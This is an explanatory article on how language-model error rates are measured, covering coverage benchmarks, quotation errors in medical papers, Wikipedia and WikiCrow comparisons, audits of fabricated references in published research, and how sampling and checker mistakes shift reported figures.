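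The test is more forgiving in two ways. The question and the requirements come from the same selection of links, so the question points the agent toward the expected material, whereas the Wiki Live Challenge asks for everything in an article. The score also isn't a simple share of requirements met. It combines breadth (*B*) and depth (*D*) as

overall coverage = √(*B* × *D*)

Breadth gives the ten directions equal weight. Depth rewards reports that follow a chain of related subjects, and the direction with the best depth score counts for about half of the total. An agent can therefore do well on depth by exploring a few directions thoroughly, so Claude's 57 percent doesn't mean it covered 57 percent of the facts.

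In one part of the study, seven models could search only a fixed copy of the English Wikipedia, which contained the material for the requirements. They scored only 32.0 to 47.9 percent. The models still had to decide which pages to open and what to include. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9 percent this way and 36.5 percent with its own web search, so access to Wikipedia may have helped, but the two setups also organized the research differently.

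### Longer articles and different lists of facts

A longer article has more chances to match a fact on the list, and neither test deducts points for length. To measure the effect of length, Huang and colleagues repeated 24 tasks with the seven models that used the Wikipedia copy, this time asking for about 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from an average of 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score fell from 49.1 to 43.3 percent. Gemma 4 31B's reports grew from their normal 643 words to 1,035, and its score rose by two points.

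Halving the length of Qwen's reports therefore lowered its score by a modest six points or so. Length explains even less of the difference between agents, where choosing the right material mattered more. In the full test, Perplexity's deep research agent wrote almost 9,000 words per report and scored 46.1 percent, while Grok 4.5 scored 51.0 percent with about 1,700 words.

The material an article is expected to contain depends on who draws up the list. Huang and colleagues first used Claude Opus 4.8 to build the tasks. They then used Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, to choose the links and write the questions and requirements for ten tasks with the same starting articles.

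| Agent | Tasks built by Claude | Tasks built by Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

Every agent lost at least 12 points, even though the starting articles and the agents were the same. The order of the four averages didn't change, which suggests that coverage is more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring how complete their work is. The questions changed along with the lists, so some of Kimi's tasks may have been harder.

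The Wiki Live Challenge takes its list of facts for each subject from a single human-written article. Two knowledgeable people writing separately about the railway bridge would also choose different facts. One might describe its construction in detail and the other the flood that closed it. If each article contained 100 facts and they had 40 in common, each would cover 40 percent of the other, even if both were entirely accurate.

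Wang and colleagues didn't test how much of a Good Article a second human author would reproduce, so it's unknown how far below human performance a score of 25 or 30 percent is. A perfect score would require making all the same choices as the Wikipedia editors, which even a competent writer couldn't be expected to do.

Some omissions are serious gaps rather than differences in selection, such as leaving the two-year closure out of an article on the bridge. A better coverage score would give more weight to facts that several independent authors considered essential. The STORM study came closer to this by asking Wikipedia editors what they found missing. They complained, for example, that STORM's article on an earthquake in West Java said too little about the long-term recovery.

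### The untraced "20 to 30 percent"

The origin of the general claim that language models are 20 to 30 percent accurate at encyclopedic work has not been traced. The Wiki Live Challenge is a possible source, since nine of its eleven coverage scores fall almost exactly within that range and it uses the words "factual accuracy". But similar numbers don't establish that anyone took the claim from this study.

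Too many other results fit the 20 to 30 percent figures to be sure what those figures measured. These results include the share of fully correct references from free chatbots in early 2025 and two Claude models' SimpleQA scores from 2024. Huang and colleagues also list six systems' scores of 21 to 33 percent on a second test of coverage, a 2026 set of highly complex questions called Super Research.

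Huang and colleagues also reprint several of the Wiki Live Challenge scores, which they label as coverage. They caution that tests with similar names may use different reference material and scoring rules. In short, the original result was that, in December 2025, most of the deep research systems tested included between a fifth and just under a third of the facts in new, unusually detailed Wikipedia articles.

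## Error rates in text that people publish

Most of the rates so far come from researchers who prompted a model and checked everything it wrote. People who publish with a chatbot's help are more selective. A student who asks for ten references might keep three, look them up, and drop the one that doesn't exist. Audits of a journal or an encyclopedia also include work by authors who used no AI. An audit can therefore find a fabricated reference in only one paper out of several hundred, even if the chatbots that some authors used fabricate one reference in five.

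Published text also contains errors that no chatbot caused. People misstated their sources long before 2022, and the rate of such errors in medical papers is close to 20 percent.

### How often medical papers misstate their sources

Medical researchers call it a quotation error when a paper cites a source for a claim the source doesn't support, even if the paper doesn't quote the source directly. Bibliographic errors, such as a misspelled name, don't count.

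An error is major if the source doesn't support the claim at all. In an early study, researchers found claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, attributed to sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error is a wrong detail, such as "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper.

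Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references had errors and 11.9 percent had major errors. By their estimate, about six of the 50 references in an average article are completely wrong. Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7 to 83 percent.

Ten years later, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, analyzed 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were inaccurate and that 8.0 percent had major errors. The estimate is lower than the earlier one because it divides errors by the number of quotations instead of the number of references. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so an article with 50 references has about 78 quotations. If 12 of those misstate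 the source, the error rate is 24 percent when divided by references but 15 percent when divided by quotations.

Many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references rather than quotations. Where a study gave only the number of references, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations. When they applied the same correction to their original 28 studies, the error rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 percent. They found no trend in the rate over roughly 40 years.

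In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) estimated that 14.5 percent of quotations contained errors and that there were about 24 errors for every 100 references. He pointed out that earlier reviewers had often reported the second number as a percentage.

The correction may go too far. The 22 studies that needed it averaged 12.7 percent, while the 24 that didn't averaged 21.5 percent. Baethge and Jergas think 16.9 percent is more likely too low than too high, partly because no study counted claims that lacked a needed citation. The figure for major errors is probably more reliable than the total, since people disagree more about small slips. In the one study that measured agreement separately for major and minor errors, two raters agreed on minor errors only moderately more than they would have by chance.

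A reader of medical papers can expect roughly one citation in six to misstate its source, and one in twelve to do so badly. These rates are not directly comparable with the 30 percent of medical statements that GPT-4o with web search left unsupported, because the people who checked GPT-4o's answers used different rules. For instance, they did not count a secondary quotation as an error. A fair comparison would need the same graders to apply one set of rules to both kinds of text.

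### Wikipedia and WikiCrow under the same check

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. At FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization, they built WikiCrow, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. WikiCrow searches the scientific literature, summarizes passages and scores them for relevance. It then uses the best summaries to write sections on the gene's structure, function, interactions and role in disease. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

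The researchers picked 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub and had WikiCrow write articles about them. They drew statements from both sets of articles and gave all the citations the same format to hide where each statement came from. Four outside experts then judged whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it. A statement with several sentences failed if any one of them was unsupported.

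The experts graded 375 statements. They set 35 aside as not applicable because the statement wasn't about biology or they couldn't open the cited source. The percentages are based on the other 340.

| Grade | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 142 (83.0%) | 104 (61.5%) |
| Cited but unsupported | 23 (13.5%) | 42 (24.9%) |
| No citation | 6 (3.5%) | 23 (13.6%) |
| All statements | 171 | 169 |

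On this check, 25 percent of the statements in Wikipedia's human-written articles were unsupported, almost twice the system's rate.

Skarlinski and colleagues conclude that WikiCrow's articles are more accurate than Wikipedia's, but their check supports a narrower claim. They told the experts to judge only whether each statement was correct according to its citation, not whether it was true. A true sentence that cited the front page of a large database therefore counted as a failure. The researchers reviewed the failures themselves and attributed 16 of Wikipedia's 42 and 10 of WikiCrow's 23 to misplaced or overly broad citations. The more serious failures, in which the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them, made up 15 percent of Wikipedia's statements and 7 percent of WikiCrow's.

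With so few statements, the real gap in the rate of unsupported statements could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 percentage points. Two or more experts graded each of 40 statements, and they disagreed about nine.

The researchers warn against extending the result to all language models. They still expect a model such as GPT-4 to invent a lot when it writes Wikipedia articles on its own. Genes also suit a system that searches research papers, because most of what is known about a gene appears in them. Biographies draw on newspapers and web pages, which may describe different people with the same name. Grokipedia, which also used search, mixed up several such people.

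### New articles that an AI detector flagged

WikiCrow's developers designed it to cite accurately, but new Wikipedia editors who use AI mostly paste in text from an ordinary chatbot. Wiki Education has examined the results. Its programs bring in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia, many of them students writing articles for a course.

In 2025 its staff used Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check all 3,078 articles created through these programs since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

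They expected many invented sources but found them in only 7 percent of the flagged articles, or about 12. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information.

Both figures are shares of articles. They don't show what share of statements lacked support or what share of references was invented. An article with one invented source among 30 counts the same as one in which every source is invented.

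Wiki Education doesn't say how many bad sentences made an article fail. If one was enough, the "more than two-thirds" result would be unremarkable for articles that people wrote themselves. If a person misstates one source in six, as medical authors do, an article with 20 citations has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one misstatement, assuming the errors are independent. Counting only major errors, the chance is still 81 percent.

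The staff also report that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. This is the stronger finding, because it is far worse than any of the human rates above. However, the staff give no exact figure and had no control group. They did not review any of the 2,900 unflagged articles in the same way, so there is no comparable failure rate for students who wrote without AI.

Choosing the 178 articles with a detector also affects the result, probably by overrepresenting careless use. Pangram flags prose that reads as if a model wrote it, so it might well miss a student who checked each claim in a chatbot's draft and rewrote the sentences, but it would catch one who pasted the draft in unread. False alarms seem to have been rare, since Pangram flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

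The share of flagged articles resembles an earlier estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks and Eggert (2024) set their detectors to flag 1 percent of articles older than GPT-3.5. At that setting, the detectors flagged over 5 percent of newly created English articles, and at least 4 of those percentage points are hard to explain as false alarms.

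In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking its participants' edits in near real time and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged as AI-generated. The earlier trend suggested that about 25 percent of participants would add AI text to live articles. Only 5 percent did, and staff removed it.

Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the flagged share of student work peaked in spring 2025 and has since dropped to just above 10 percent. Most of that work is in drafts and exercises rather than live articles, so the figure can't be compared with the 5.8 percent of new articles. Staff now treat a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof that AI wrote it. They remove the text from the live article and ask its author to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the author can do so, the text may go back.

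Some of the decline may come from students disguising AI text better. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much of it Pangram misses. The update also includes no new rate for failed verification, so the two-thirds figure still describes articles written before the summer of 2025 with the chatbots of that time.

### Wikipedia's rule against model-written text

Until recently, English Wikipedia had only a narrow rule on using language models. Under the two-sentence guideline of November 24, 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, editors were not supposed to use them to create new articles from scratch. The guideline didn't mention adding a model's paragraphs to an existing article.

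On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia editors accepted a broader policy. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, it prohibits the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content" because such text often violates Wikipedia's core policies. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reprints the two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing or use one to translate an article from another language. The first exception comes with a warning that a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

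More than 40 editors discussed the change, and most supported it. For *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) spoke to Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change. Lebleu was worried about AI agents as well as people, since an agent can edit around the clock. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the new rule still wasn't strict enough.

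The rule covers the text of articles, so editors can still use a chatbot to look for sources, as Wiki Education recommends. But the rule makes later error rates harder to interpret, because editors who paste in a chatbot's paragraph now have a reason to hide it, and other editors have a reason to delete text they recognize as a chatbot's. The model-written text that remains on Wikipedia will increasingly be text that someone has rewritten, checked or disguised.

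### Fabricated references in medical journals

Programs can check scholarly papers on a much larger scale because their reference lists follow a standard form. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They examined 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free library of biomedical articles.

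CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the researchers' program checked references. The program fetched the official record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the citation in the paper. If the two differed in more than formatting, it searched four databases for the cited title. The reference counted as an error if the title turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere. The researchers estimated that 91 percent of the references the program classified as fabricated really were.

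Topaz and colleagues' program would have detected most of the references that GPT-4o fabricated in the mental health study, because the DOIs led to real articles on other subjects.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they could check, or about one in 24,000. The rate per paper is much higher and has risen quickly.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
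| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

News reports also gave a third rate, 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026. This is higher than one paper in 277, or 36 per 10,000, apparently because it counts fabricated references rather than papers, and an affected paper often has more than one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) leads with a 12-fold increase, which fits the count of references, since the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

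Most of the 2,810 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references the researchers checked were invented. The invented references had plausible titles on that narrow subject and the names of real urologists.

The count is almost certainly too low. The audit covered only references with an identifier, which excluded about 28 million of the 126 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit would often have skipped fabricated references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. They also couldn't determine the cause. Possible causes include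 chatbots and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

### An estimate of 146,932

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found a far larger number. They took 111 million references from four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before journal review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth was a sample of one-tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central.

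They looked up each title in two large databases and then searched for the remaining ones on Google Scholar. Some titles always fail such a search, because the program misreads them or because no database lists the work. This was already true before ChatGPT, and the failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as a baseline and count only the increase since then as hallucinated references:

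hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

They therefore can't tell which references are fabricated, only how many more titles are missing than expected. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central.

The total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection. The researchers' estimates ran to August, which they put at about 12,700, and they assumed the trend would continue to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August number came from PubMed Central, and they must have scaled up that part from their sample.

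That makes about 8,100 hallucinated references in PubMed Central in one month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. As a share of references, the estimate for August 2025 is roughly 20 times the rate they found at the end of that year. Both audits nevertheless show a sharp rise from mid-2024.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Topaz and colleagues skipped references without an identifier and confirmed the rest one by one. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their estimate would also rise if anything besides fabrication made titles harder to find after 2022, such as authors citing more reports that no database lists.

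Zhao and colleagues nevertheless consider their estimate a lower bound. Their matching allows for misspelled titles, and they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference that several papers cited would pass. They also found more missing titles in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, as one would expect if chatbots caused the increase. Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference.

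### Conference papers and false alarms

Some conferences have higher rates than medical journals. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated references in 20 computational linguistics papers from 2024, or 0.28 percent of those examined, and in 275 from 2025, or 2.59 percent. At EMNLP 2025, a large conference, the share was 3.7 percent. These are shares of papers, so they can't be compared with Zhao and colleagues' shares of references.

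Audits on this scale also produce many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, used software that flagged 464 suspicious references. The researchers checked these by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be invented. At the field's largest conference, the number of confirmed hallucinations rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

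This problem invalidated almost all of one audit. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 percent of the citations in survey papers about AI could not be traced. The revised version withdraws that figure. The program had garbled titles and identifiers when it read the references from PDF files, which made them look just like fabrications.

Badalova and Mayr used three documents to test five programs that look for fabricated references. The most sensitive program caught 32 of the 33 bad references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. In a journal where 3 references in 1,000 are fabricated, a program with those rates would wrongly flag about 500 references for every three fabricated ones.

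### From one reference in five to one in several hundred

Laboratory tests have found that models fabricate 20 percent or more of their references. In PubMed Central, even the higher of the two audits puts the share at 0.27 percent. Both can be right, because three things determine the published rate:

published rate = *m* × *f* × *k*

Here *m* is the share of all published references that authors took from a model, *f* is the share of a model's references that are fabricated, and *k* is the share of those fabrications that nobody removes before publication. A laboratory test measures only *f*.

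If authors took 5 percent of their references from a model, the model fabricated 20 percent of those, and the authors or editors caught 73 percent of the fabrications, the rate of fabricated references in published text would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.27, or 0.27 percent. The rate would be the same if authors took only 1.35 percent of their references from the model and nobody caught any fabrications, so the audits can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

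For the second case, the next table gives the share of references in each of the four collections that would have to come unchecked from a model to produce the August 2025 rates. The last column assumes a better model that fabricates only 5 percent of its references.

| Collection | Estimated rate | If models fabricate 20% | If models fabricate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 1.1% | 4% |
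| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 1.4% | 5% |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 2.0% | 8% |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 9.6% | 38% |

The shares for the first three collections are all plausible, so a rate well under 1 percent in published papers is not evidence that chatbots rarely fabricate references. Zhao and colleagues describe the laboratory rates of 19.9 to 91.4 percent as a likely upper bound because those tests leave out the person who might notice a fabricated reference.

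Moderators and journals account for little of the gap between 20 percent and 0.27 percent. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. If both filters applied to the same paper, about two-thirds of its fabricated references would remain. Most of the gap must therefore arise before submission, because authors check the references a chatbot gives them or take few references from chatbots.

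The published rate can also rise while models improve. If the share of references that authors took from models rose from 1 to 5 percent, and the share of those that were fabricated fell from 40 to 20 percent, the overall fabrication rate before any checking would rise from 0.4 to 1 percent. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign that the increase was leveling off, even though chatbots with web search had become common by then.

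Both audits count only references to works that don't exist, so they miss real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is more common and harder to detect. Wiki Education's review also suggests that it is more common, since about ten times as many of its flagged articles failed verification as contained an invented source.

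## How samples and checkers change the figure

Two careful teams can apply the same definition to the same chatbot and publish different percentages because they collect different references and their checkers make different mistakes. Either difference can change the figure by ten percentage points.

### The interval around 34 of 119

The 28.6 percent that Chelli and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is 34 hallucinated references out of 119. It describes those 119 exactly. But anyone who quotes it wants to know about other references that GPT-4 would have given in reply to similar requests, and another batch of 119 would probably have contained a different number of bad ones. The standard error estimates how much a share *p*, measured on *n* items, varies from batch to batch:

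standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for GPT-4's rate of hallucinated references is 4.1 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, and a version suited to small samples runs from 21 to 37 percent. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 870 references.

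Comparisons between models are even less certain. In the same study, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 55 of 139 references, 11 points more than GPT-4, but the interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 22 points. The study's test for differences in hallucination rates across all three chatbots was highly significant, but Bard's rate of 91.4 percent would have been enough to produce that result.

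The uncertainty is larger still, because these calculations treat the 119 references as independent. The references came from only 11 prompts, with 5 to 22 from each. References in the same answer share a topic, and the model's accuracy may vary by topic. The model can also repeat a faulty pattern within an answer. In one answer that Chelli and colleagues reproduce, four of five titles begin with "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic".

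Survey statisticians allow for such groups, or clusters, by multiplying the square of the standard error by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of references per prompt, and *r* is the correlation between references from the same prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). When prompts produce different numbers of references, *m* is an average that gives more weight to prompts with more references. For GPT-4, it is about 13.6. A correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to 16–41 percent, and 0.2 to 13–44 percent. If *r* were 1, the 119 references would be about as informative as nine independent ones.

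Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyzed two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping of questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on the other. Because the effect varies so much, researchers need to calculate it from their own data. They can reduce it by covering more topics and asking for fewer references on each.

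Many studies leave out confidence intervals. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them, notes that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, a study of heart failure advice, reports them. It checked 108 answers from each chatbot and found hallucinations in 5.6 percent of DeepSeek's (interval 2.6 to 11.6) and 14.8 percent of Perplexity's (9.3 to 22.7). The analysis also allowed for answers to the same question being related. ChatGPT's rate of 7.4 percent was too close to DeepSeek's for the study to distinguish them.

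### When the checker makes mistakes

A larger sample doesn't remove errors that a checker makes consistently. Naser checked 8,471 references from DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured a hallucination rate of 28.9 percent, with a narrow interval of 28.0 to 29.9 percent. Under a more lenient matching rule, the rate for the same references was 14.0 percent.

A checker can miss real errors and can flag good items by mistake. Together, these determine the rate it reports:

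observed rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good items wrongly flagged

Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are fabricated. A checker that catches 90 percent of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 10 percent of the real ones will flag 90 of each, so half of its flags will be wrong. The measured fabrication rate will be 18 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

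| True error rate | Rate this checker reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% |

False alarms inflate the measured error rate more when the true rate is low. A checker like this would report an error rate of about 10 percent even for a model that made no errors.

If both shares are known, anyone can reverse the calculation. With *c* for the share of errors caught and *f* for the share of good items wrongly flagged,

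true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the correct 10 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Researchers have to estimate both shares by having people label a sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 fabricated and 100 real references, and the checker gets 90 of each right. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives an interval of about 2 to 16 percent for the corrected rate. Even if the checker has processed millions of other references, only more human labels can narrow that interval further.

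A single agreement rate is not enough to correct the figure for a checker's mistakes. If 10 percent of the references are fabricated, a program that accepts every reference agrees with a perfect human checker 90 percent of the time but reports no fabrication. Missed errors and false flags can also cancel out. If 25 percent of items contain errors, a checker that misses 30 percent of those errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good items reports the correct rate, although 30 percent of the items it flags are good.

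The correction also assumes that the checker performs equally well on the labeled sample and the new text. It still works if the new text has more or fewer errors, but not if those errors are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this problem can arise when researchers measure a checker's mistakes once and apply the same correction to several models. If the checker misses more errors in one model's fluent prose, that model will look more accurate than it is.

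### How often people and judge models agree

Checkers agree most readily on whether a reference is correct, while deciding whether a source supports a statement leaves more room for judgment. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, the two specialists gave the same verdict on 286 of 300 references (95.3 percent).

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o at checking citations in answers from 45 entries to TREC, a yearly test of search systems. Trained judges hired by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labeled how well 6,742 sentences were supported by the first passage each one cited, choosing full, partial or no support. GPT-4o labeled the same pairs separately and chose the same label as the judges 56 percent of the time.

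Human checkers found no support in 2,338 pairs (35 percent), while GPT-4o, checking the same answers, found none in 1,211 (18 percent). The ranking of the systems changed much less between checkers, so GPT-4o was more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often any of them failed.

The human judges were sometimes wrong. Another person re-examined 537 of the disputed pairs. On those from the set that people had labeled without help, this person agreed with the original judge 31 percent of the time and with GPT-4o 51 percent. These percentages cover only disputed pairs, so they don't measure how often two people would agree across all pairs. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit when the passage only shared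 the sentence's theme.

On a separate set of topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of the increase may have come from judges accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves. Human review is therefore a weaker test of the model when reviewers see its label first.

Several studies report closer agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a DeepSeek model judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labeled 49 claims together, and the researchers then compared judge models with each person on about 100 claims. In *GANDR* (2026), two people with legal training and an automatic tool sorted legal claims into four categories.

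| Study | Two people agreed | Judge model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 91.4% | 88.6% and 91.4% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 87.8% | 80.4% to 90.2%, with one of the two people |
| *GANDR* | 88.5% | 45.8% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Disputed pairs only | 56% |

In the first three studies, two people disagreed on 9 to 12 percent of the items, slightly less than in the older work by Liu and colleagues (about 18 percent) and in SourceCheckup's medical test (about 14 percent). The legal tool scored low partly because it had four categories to choose from. It often matched people's judgment that a claim lacked adequate support but gave the claim a different label, so a yes-or-no comparison would have given it a higher score.

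Disagreement between checkers changes a published error rate only if one checker flags more statements than the other. Two checkers who disagree on 12 of 100 statements report the same rate if each flags six that the other accepts, but their rates differ by 12 percentage points if one flags all 12. In the audit of generative search, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a stricter rule against overstatement.

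Some studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the majority view of three people had kappas of 0.788 to 0.879, based on 200 items for each of five kinds of judgment. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.763 for one part of its data, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 citations.

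Researchers can limit the effect of a judge model's errors by using the model only where simpler checks fail. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their judge model's labels with a person's on 521 bibliographic details, and about 80 percent matched. But replacing the model's labels with the person's changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, because direct text comparison had already settled 94 percent of all the details.

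Even experts can find it hard to judge whether a specialized claim is true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with PhD-level expertise to check deep research reports in their own fields. The team hid claims with known answers among the others and told the experts to expect such tests. The experts judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored about 80 percent.

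The experts then reviewed disputes in which an AI agent challenged a label and supplied evidence. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 percent. One unaided expert's opinion is therefore a poor standard for judging a model on such material. Writing down the reason for each label helps because another checker can then challenge it.

### Sources that checkers can't open or find

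A model can cite a good source that the checker can't access. If the checker counts this as a failure, the published rate reflects both the model's mistakes and the limits of the checker's software, subscriptions and databases.

Paywalls and sites that turn away automated visitors often make working links fail an automated check. In the tests for *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, between 6.6 and 17.0 percent of each model's links returned an "access forbidden" code, mostly from academic publishers. The researchers reopened 383 of these links in a full web browser, and 99.7 percent led to working sites, though most still blocked access to the page. A reader can therefore test such a link by opening it in an ordinary browser, then through a library subscription if necessary.

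How a study counts blocked pages can be enough to produce a figure between 20 and 30 percent. Reddit limits automated requests, and 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit. The researchers opened some of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5 percent. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7 percent.

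A checker who can't open a cited page can't tell whether it supports the statement. Suppose 15 of 100 cited pages are behind a paywall and 60 of the other 85 support their statements. The support rate among readable pages is 71 percent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 60 to 75 percent, depending on how many of the paywalled pages support their statements. A study can report both the 71 percent and the range.

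If a link doesn't work, checkers can try it again on another day, in case the site was temporarily down, and then look for an archived copy. An archived copy also shows whether the page supported the statement. Links in human writing stop working too. The link study cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible.

A changed page is harder to notice because the link still works. A local museum might correct the cost of the invented railway bridge a month after a chatbot cited its page, and a checker would then find a different figure there. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving every cited page on the day they collect the answers. If they didn't, they can compare the current page with archived copies from just before and after that date.

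Databases also lack many real works. Naser had a search-enabled model look for 75 references that scored below even the lenient cutoff, and it found that eight were real. To find works missing from a database, a checker can search the web for the exact title, look in a library catalog, and open the journal issue that the reference names. Researchers can also run references known to be real through the same program. The share it rejects is an estimate of *f* in the correction formula, provided that these references cover the same fields, years and publication types as the ones being checked.

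Statements can fail for the same reason. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an automatic audit of AI-written research could not verify 198 records against a fixed set of evidence. When GPT-6 Astra searched the web, it classified 135 of them as supported and 35 as departing from the evidence, and left 28 unresolved. Counting all 198 as errors would have given more than five times the 35 found by the web search. Human reviewers kept the automatic label on 14 of the 20 records they checked, so the new counts are also approximate.

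### How a figure ages

A chatbot's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Newer models don't always fabricate less, so readers can't adjust an old figure by assuming steady progress. The most reliable way to update it is to run the same prompts on the current version and check the answers by the same rules.

Free and paid accounts may use different models or search tools, and the Tow Center's results differed between them, so a figure for one may not apply to the other.

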